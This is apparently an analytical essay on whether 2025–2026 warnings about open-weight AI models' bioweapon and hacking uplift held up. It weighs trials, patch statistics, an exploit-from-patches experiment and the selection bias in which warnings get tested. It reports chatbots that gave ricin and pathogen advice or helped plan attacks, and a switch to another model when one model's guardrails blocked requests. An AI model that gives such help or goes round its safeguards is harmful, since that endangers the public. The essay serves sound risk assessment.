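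The scores were closest on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. Using OpenAI's figures, Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b trailed o3 by 1.2 percentage points, and that DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. OpenAI's own accounts differ on the order. Wallace and colleagues put the specially trained version one point above o3, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) ranks o3 first. A one-point difference hardly matters, but the models did much better on some tests than on others.

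| OpenAI's test | Human score for comparison | Models' results, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% for a strong PhD scientist, 80% for a group of experts answering together | Between the two |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% on average | Above |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong PhD scientist | Below |

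The 1.2-point gap is also weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI rated o3 below "High" and had not warned about it. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that ChatGPT Agent was roughly level with o3 on tasks that gained little from searching several sources, but better on tasks where such searching helped. On ten questions that required a thorough literature search, ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. So an open model could match o3 on tacit knowledge and still lack ChatGPT Agent's advantage in research.

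The comparison may also underestimate the Chinese models, because OpenAI did not give them the extra training or web browsing that its own model had. Stronger open models existed by late 2026 and may well have passed the level that worried OpenAI in July 2025, but that would make the relevant quiet period even shorter.

### Attacks and attempts on record

No biological attack is publicly known to have succeeded because of help from AI. In September 2026 *The New York Times* concluded that AI had not yet enabled a lone user to make deadly pathogens, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, told the newspaper that chatbots had so far had a relatively limited net effect on the risk. He and others were more worried about specialised models trained directly on DNA and other biological data.

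However, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development". Fox News' *Bioweapon threat exposed as Anthropic sounds alarm on foreign actors* (2026) reports that they were outside the United States and had planned experiments on bird flu, the chikungunya virus and toxins. Some were gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen new abilities. These cases are poor evidence for OpenAI's warning about novices, because trained scientists already have much of the skill that novices lack.

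In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that some ChatGPT users had asked about making pathogens more dangerous and about producing the poison ricin. According to Mediafax's account of the Journal's report, the chatbot gave instructions, and OpenAI banned the accounts but did not alert the authorities. People familiar with similar requests to several companies' chatbots could not say whether the users meant to make weapons or were testing the systems.

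Court records give firmer evidence of possession but may not show whether AI was involved. Phillips (2026) reports in *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin* that a federal grand jury in Ohio indicted a man over ricin in autumn 2026. Neither charge depends on whether he used a chatbot. People were making ricin long before chatbots existed. CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026) lists cases going back to 1978, including letters to the White House in 2003 and 2013. Ricin does not spread from person to person, so even an AI-assisted ricin murder would only weakly support warnings about pandemics.

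### What to make of the silence

Sceptics are right that years of capable open models without an attack count as evidence, especially against the more dramatic forecasts. Someone who thought in August 2025 that open models had an even chance of causing an attack within a year should now be much less confident. Sceptics can also point out that a model's answers may add little to what is available in a library. In April 2026 The New York Times published biosecurity experts' accounts of alarming advice that chatbots had given them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the advice reflected public information and did not enable harm in the real world, as SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) recounts.

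People who take the warnings seriously answer that the chance of an attack was always small and the damage would be very large. Suppose an attack would kill a million people, and there is a 2% chance of one each year if the warning is true. If the warning is as likely to be true as false, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. After ten years without an attack, it is still about 9,000, so a precaution that was worthwhile at the start is probably still worthwhile.

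That argument is sound if the 2% estimate is right, but we can't tell whether it is from the years without an attack. Anyone could defend almost any restriction by multiplying a small invented probability by an enormous number of deaths. A person who says that the absence of attacks proves little therefore needs other evidence for the probability. How much evidence they need depends on how much people lose from the precaution. They lose far less when a company blocks one narrow kind of request in a hosted model than when it withholds the whole model, although some scientists told The New York Times that tighter limits on biology could slow medical research.

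### Trials with novices

A controlled trial can measure how much a model helps people even when no attack has occurred. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with is not known to cause disease.

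The models available in the trial included Claude Opus 4, and the safety classifiers were off. The trial therefore tested a model that Anthropic had warned about, without the protection Anthropic had added, so there was no need to find a comparable release.

The core sequence consisted of three tasks, which were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either, though the AI group did better on four of the five tasks in the study. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI.

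This result is weak evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that, at the low rate observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would have required roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

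Combining the results from all five tasks makes better use of the data. From the combined results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the one they had planned. The models probably helped a little, and a very large benefit looks unlikely.

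Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack is 1% without AI, and a model multiplies both that chance and success on these tasks by the same factor. A factor of 1.4 would raise the chance to 1.4%, and a factor of 2.6 would raise it to 2.6%. The second increase, 1.6 percentage points, is not far below the 2% in the earlier example. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a serious risk, but it narrowed the range in eight weeks, whereas it would take centuries to distinguish 1% from 1.4% by counting attacks.

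Novices do much better with AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments spent up to 13 hours on such tasks. Those with AI improved substantially and beat experts on several tests. The difference between these results and those of the laboratory trial is probably due in part to physical skill. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and a video can show how to handle cells, which written advice can't.

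Neither study shows what a determined attacker could do with a model from late 2026. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which made the tasks easier than they would be in a real plot. But their participants had only eight weeks, used older models and had no wish to hurt anyone. The researchers caution against treating the result as a worst case.

### Attempts, arrests and near misses

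Attempts are more common than successful attacks, so counting them makes an increase easier to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police normally make 20 arrests a year for trying to produce biological weapons or toxins. If a model's release doubled the rate, one year's count would probably be enough to detect the change. If arrests were independent and the underlying rate had not changed, a year with 40 or more would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

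Such a rise could still come from more policing, or from people who would have tried anyway and now ask a chatbot first. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), in *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. Those plots are good evidence that violent people use AI, but to learn whether AI made them more dangerous, an investigator would have to find out what they could have done without it.

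Arrests may also come years after the crime, so a check that dates crimes by arrests can be off by years. In 2011 investigators found ricin in an Ohio man's foreclosed home, and he admitted that he had made it ten years earlier.

Company records can reveal attempts sooner but, as with cyberattacks, almost only those made with hosted models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about open-weight models in general. So does *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which GLM-5.3's developer wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

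Official tests can show whether a model will help someone who asks. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in planning a bombing and an attack on the electrical grid. The safeguards failed, but the tests did not involve biology, and the investigators did not carry out the plans, so the tests don't show whether the advice would have worked.

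Near misses, in which someone makes real progress towards an attack but fails, can supply some of the missing evidence. Investigators can establish how far the person got and what stopped them. With the suspect's chat records, they can also check which mistakes the model corrected and which it introduced. Experts who tried ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI found errors that could have made a person with some experience waste months of work and thousands of dollars. A few near misses can't establish how often plots occur, and the police may only find the careless plotters. But if a model had guided an untrained person through the steps that most of Hong's participants failed, that one case would be much stronger evidence for the warnings of 2025 than another year without an attack would be against them.

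## Allowing for what defenders and developers did in the meantime

Attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 in late August 2026 faced different defences from those they would have faced in April, because defenders had used the roughly 20 weeks in between to prepare. The effects of the August release therefore don't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released its model in April. If little harm followed, the danger might have been small all along, or the warning might have led people to avert it.

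The year 2000 problem is the usual example of a warning that may have prevented the harm it predicted. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, programmers spent years correcting them, and little broke on 1 January 2000. That outcome is equally consistent with a successful repair and an exaggerated danger. Mowshowitz made this comparison in October, when website operators were rushing to fix the PHP flaws, and added that defenders now have tighter deadlines.

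Repairs can explain a lack of harm only if defenders made enough of them in time.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

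Finding a flaw protects users only after the software's maker repairs it and they install the repair. Anthropic's May report gives no total for repairs to the partners' own products, but there were signs that partners were repairing flaws quickly. Palo Alto Networks, for example, had just put out a release with over five times its usual number of patches.

The figures for open-source software are more detailed. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and people then had to check the model's findings before reporting them to the maintainers, who are often volunteers.

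| Stage reached by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and that serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Of the 530 reports, 175 went straight to maintainers, at their request, with only the model's assessment of severity. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days that industry convention allows, some had probably made fixes without announcing them, and many were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

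Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". He thought Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since details of an unpatched flaw help attackers, but outsiders then have to rely on the company's own totals.

Those totals improved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one also rose, from 1,499 to 4,458.

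Many of the November reports were recent, so the 12% is a little unfair to maintainers. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 flaws, or 61%, still had no known patch more than five months later. Anthropic has withdrawn some reports and misses some patches, so the true share may be lower. Anthropic also wrote in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched, which leaves out the slow ones.

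*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written nearly five months into the project, gives the count closest to GLM-5.3's release. Fewer than 10% of the 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. Even the higher number is only 1.6% of the findings, though many of the rest may be minor or mistaken. Among the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

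None of these counts includes installation, the last step. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines "patched upstream" as meaning that a patch has landed after the report, whether or not anyone has installed it. The PHP flaws showed how much installation can matter. Mowshowitz quotes an analysis of 7.2 million PHP websites, which found that 46.1% of those that revealed their version were running one that no longer received regular support. PHP's developers made minimal fixes for three of the old versions, but each site's operator still had to install them.

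So by late August most of the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed. The partners had probably fixed their own products much more thoroughly, but nobody outside can say how much more.

Partial repair also protects less than the percentages suggest, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose a program has ten flaws that would let an attacker in, and the attacker's model finds each with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. If the maker has fixed a share s of them, the attacker finds at least one with probability

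1 − 0.7^(10(1 − s)).

With no fixes, an attacker has a 97% chance of breaking in. Fixing one flaw lowers that chance to 96%, fixing five lowers it to 83%, and fixing nine lowers it to 30%. Most of the protection comes from the last few repairs. If defenders had fixed half the flaws by August, the program would have been nearly as easy to break into as in April.

### Other preparations

A count of Glasswing's repairs understates how much defenders did between April and August. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that in June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to prepare for faster attacks. In the same week, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits announced Patch the Planet, a project to secure open-source software.

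These efforts also make it harder to say what the April warning achieved, because some of the preparation would have happened even if Anthropic had said nothing. Uren believed the agencies acted because capable models were already spreading, and he described a hacker in Addis Ababa who used models from late 2025 to break into at least 14 companies.

Z.ai's two-week delay before it released GLM-5.3's weights gave defenders far less time. By Anthropic's figures, patching a serious flaw took about two weeks, which would have left users no time to install the patch. The delay could have protected a few programs whose developers patched quickly, but it was too short to explain an autumn with few attacks.

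### Would an open-weight Mythos in April have been fine?

In early October, Lambert used GLM-5.3 to judge Anthropic's April decision. By all measures, he wrote, the model had crossed the capability threshold that Mythos Preview set. Its weights had been public for over a month, with little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been more or less fine. He expected that such a leak would have led to more incidents, but as "an acceleration" of existing trends rather than a step change in risk.

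The argument carries a result from the autumn back to the spring. Let H(model, season) be the harm that follows an open release of that model in that season, over the same number of weeks. Lambert saw part of H(GLM-5.3, autumn) and wanted H(Mythos, spring). The difference between them is

[H(Mythos, spring) − H(Mythos, autumn)] + [H(Mythos, autumn) − H(GLM-5.3, autumn)].

The first bracket is the effect of everything that changed in the world between the two seasons, and the second is the effect of the difference between the models. Lambert's conclusion follows if the harm in autumn was small and the sum of the two brackets is also small.

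A month was too short to establish that the harm in autumn was small, and reports of AI-driven attacks multiplied soon after he wrote. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in building browser exploits but was probably weaker elsewhere. Barry reports a broader measure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August was January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so by that index the withheld ability may not have been fully public even in the autumn. But Mythos Preview was probably expensive to run, so fewer attackers could have afforded to use it, which might have limited the harm from releasing it.

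The combined effect of changes in the world is harder to estimate, because some would have made an April release more harmful and others less. By August, defenders had repaired some flaws, and companies and governments were on the alert. Attackers had also been able to download GLM-5.2 since June, so GLM-5.3 gave them a smaller improvement than Mythos Preview would have given them in April. These changes suggest that an April release would have done more harm. But attackers had less practice with AI agents in April, and Google did not see the ARTEX harness in its investigations until late August. Their inexperience would have slowed them at first, but they could have kept the downloaded weights and built their tools while defenders were still starting repairs.

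The low patch rates support Lambert's argument. The fewer flaws Glasswing had fixed by August, the more the software then resembled April's, and the safer it is to apply the August result to April. Crediting Glasswing with a quiet autumn is harder, because that would take far more repairs than the open-source figures show. Anyone who does so can still point to the partners' products, which run a large part of the internet and for which the figures are missing.

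In April, Lambert had asked how much people could fix in the most important software with months of private access to such a model, and what would never get fixed. His October argument would have been stronger if he had worked through that question. It shows only that an April release was not certain to cause a disaster, not that it would have been fine.

On 30 October, after that month's run of serious flaws, Lambert partly reconsidered. He largely stood by what he had written but was "nervous about it", and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming, which he described as a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He thought the word still suited people who already expected a hard transition, but understated the trouble for anyone who had not expected turbulence. He took reports of strain on cyber first responders as a sign that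 the system was working, and he distinguished technology companies having to work extra hard from public infrastructure going down.

His revision of how bad October was matters less to the April question than it might seem. Defenders, many of them using closed models, had found most of the month's famous flaws, so the burst of disclosures is weak evidence of what attackers would have done with an open model in the spring.

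### Open models in defenders' hands

Lambert also said he was closer to the view that open models provide balance between attack and defence. If defenders can download a strong model too, the harm from an open release has to be weighed against the attacks it prevents.

Defenders have also used AI models. Axios reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws by mid-August, over 1,000 of them high or critical, including some in the Linux kernel. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. When Hugging Face was investigating a breach that involved OpenAI's models, the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. According to a message from its founder, quoted by Mowshowitz, the Internet Archive used Claude during the PHP emergency to write fixes for its older versions of PHP, and ran simulated attacks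 with models on its own machines. Fasano and colleagues criticised GLM-5.3's weak safeguards but accepted that its abilities could also benefit defenders.

Withholding Mythos Preview also had a downside for defenders. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had reached only about 200 organisations even after the expansion.

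How much an open release in April would have helped the others depends on what was holding them back. Volunteer maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, so a better way of finding flaws would mostly have added to their backlog. Companies that repair their own code were less constrained. According to Anthropic, customers of its Claude Security product used a weaker, publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, over 20 times the number of open-source patches Anthropic knew of by then. Companies with their own engineers could probably have made good use of Mythos Preview in April, but shared open-source software would have gained less, and attackers would have had the model too.

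It is unclear whether the gains would have outweighed the attacks. To find out, an investigator would have to count both the attacks and the flaws that defenders found with the open model and fixed before anybody exploited them.

### Fixes that tell attackers where to look

A security fix can help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. In October, Ament, Edelman, Barry and colleagues at Epoch AI (2026) measured this danger in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They studied the patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone can read its fixes before the version that contains them ships.

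The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a current version of Firefox and only the information that was public when that version came out. After the first instruction it worked alone, for up to 48 hours. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each time producing a web page that could take a file from a visitor's computer without a click. A successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No company hosting the model blocked the work, although the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

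The $1,000 figure excludes much of the preparation. The Firefox effort cost more than $100,000 in total, including early trials and a realistic test environment, so the first criminal to try it might pay far more than the second. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that published fixes did not give the model enough to attack the most recent versions. It also needed a flaw nobody had reported, which it rediscovered in every attempt. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, and the researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks harder.

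About $100,000 of attempts against Google's Chrome browser produced no comparable attack. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed, so the result does not prove that Chrome is safe.

The Firefox result shows the limits of a head start. Mozilla had used its early access to fix 271 flaws in the spring, but a model of roughly the same class still got through every version tested in the autumn. A head start lets defenders clear out old flaws, but it helps much less with the new fixes they publish every week, because attackers can use each fix to find a flaw that users still have.

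Finding more bugs can even enlarge this opening. The average number of fixes that are public but not yet shipped equals the rate at which developers publish them multiplied by the average wait before they ship. In a hypothetical case where developers publish ten security fixes a week and the average wait is four weeks, an average of 40 fixes are public but not yet shipped. If AI raises the rate to 50 a week, developers have to cut the wait to less than a week to keep that average at 40.

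Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates. Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough and advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them. According to KIberblick, the researchers worry most about routers and phones, where updates often take weeks or months.

The experiment doesn't show that criminals did any of this, and the paper makes no claim about whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall. It matters for the April warning because somebody with Mythos Preview's weights in the spring could also have exploited the patch gap, which Glasswing's months of private access did not close. For this kind of attack, April and October were therefore more alike than the phrase "head start" suggests.

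### Which warnings get tested

Lambert's April essay described the fear of an open-weight Mythos as the latest of several such fears. People had called open models extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and again when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Lambert wrote that both waves "came and went". He made an exception for image generators, which he thought had already crossed a red line by enabling sexual deepfakes. Still, several false alarms seem to make the next warning less credible.

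A release that causes no harm should count for less against a warning than it seems to, because developers choose which warnings get tested. A company that has built a comparable model can assess the danger before deciding whether to release it. It will probably release the model if the danger looks small, but may wait, add safeguards or remove the capability if the danger looks large. False alarms may therefore be overrepresented among the warnings that outsiders can check.

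Suppose that developers have issued 100 warnings, of which 50 are sound and 50 are false. Rivals release comparable models in 10 of the sound cases and 30 of the false ones. Outsiders can then check 40 warnings, and 30 of them, or 75%, are false alarms. Anyone who applied that rate to all 100 warnings would greatly overestimate the number of false alarms, since only half the warnings were false.

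If the chances of release were known, outsiders could correct the count by dividing each group by its chance of being tested, which gives 10 / 0.2 = 50 sound warnings and 30 / 0.6 = 50 false ones. But nobody knows those chances, so outsiders can say only that between 10 and 70 of the 100 warnings were sound, depending on how many of the 60 untested ones were.

The timing of a release can have the same effect even when the model comes out. A rival may hold its model until others have published something similar, when attackers gain little from one more. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 only after two students had published a copy. A developer may also wait for defences to improve, as Anthropic did before it released Fable 5 with new filters. In both cases, the release tests a milder danger than the original warning described.

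If every developer withholds a capability, no release can test the warnings about it. This may be starting to happen with hacking. Ament and colleagues thought that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November, might be better than GLM-5.3 at the kind of work they had tested, but Moonshot reportedly reduced the model's cyber functions before release. If other Chinese companies do the same, GLM-5.3 could remain the best available test of the April warning for some time.

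But selection doesn't always favour false alarms. A developer that cares little about the danger, or that gains customers from the dangerous skill, will release the model anyway. Axios reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities and said so when it announced the delay, so it is a poor example of a company waiting until release was harmless. People's memories may also bias the record, because after a disaster they look for the warning that preceded it, but they easily forget a warning followed by nothing unless a critic keeps a list.

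The best protection is to list the warnings before looking at outcomes and to keep the untested ones on the list. Anyone who cites a record of false alarms should be able to say how many warnings that record leaves out.

### Was the warning wrong, or did it work?

If little harm follows a comparable release, we can't tell from the total number of attacks whether the warning was a false alarm or led people to prevent the harm. Comparing attacks across software projects might show which, because Glasswing helped some projects months before others.

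An investigator could take 100 open-source projects whose developers had fixed the flaws found by Mythos Preview by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, and 100 similar projects whose developers had not. They would then compare how many attacks through flaws in each group succeeded in the six months before the release and the six months after. The numbers below are invented.

| Projects with early fixes | Projects without early fixes | Likeliest explanation |
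|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 12 | From 10 to 30 | The danger was real, and the fixes averted part of it |
| From 10 to 12 | From 10 to 12 | The danger was small, or attackers have not yet begun |
| From 10 to 30 | From 10 to 30 | The danger was real, and the fixes did not help |

If the projects with early fixes would otherwise have been attacked at the same rate as the rest, the fixes in the top row prevented about 18 attacks. Before crediting the warning for the low number of attacks in the autumn, supporters of the April decision should expect to find, as in the table, that attacks were concentrated in software that wasn't fixed early. If attackers left that software alone too, the fixes can't be the reason there were so few attacks.

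Similar projects are hard to find. Anthropic reports the most severe flaws first, and makers with paid staff fix them faster, so the two groups may differ in how attractive they are to attackers and how well they are defended. Delays in Anthropic's own checking offer a fairer comparison. On 22 May, 827 confirmed serious flaws were waiting for Anthropic to report them. If their place in the queue depended mainly on when somebody had time for them, comparing equally severe flaws from the front and back of the queue would be almost like comparing groups chosen at random.

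Even a lottery would not remove every problem. Attackers who find one program repaired may move to an unrepaired one, which makes the fixes look more useful than they were. Many programs also share components, so one early fix can protect programs in both groups and make the fixes look less useful than they were.

Another check is to count the flaws that Mythos Preview found in the spring and attackers exploited in the autumn. An open release in April could have given attackers those flaws months earlier. Anthropic built its ledger for roughly this kind of check. The ledger holds a hash for each finding, a short code computed from the details, so anyone can confirm that the details match when Anthropic later publishes them. But Garrity found that Anthropic had updated the ledger only in two large batches, so its public dates don't show when each flaw was revealed. He also found 18 flaws that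 maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people do find the same flaws independently.

Laboratories could test the effect of the repairs more directly by running GLM-5.3 on the April and August versions of the same programs, under the same time limit, and comparing how many it breaks into. If it did about as well on both, the repairs made little difference, and Lambert would have better grounds for applying the autumn's result to the spring. If it broke into many of the April versions and few of the August ones, the head start gave real protection. Laboratories would have to withhold every fix published after April from the model, as Epoch AI's researchers withheld later information about Firefox. Even then, GLM-5.3 may have learned about some of the spring's fixes during training, which would make the April versions look easier to attack than they were at the time.
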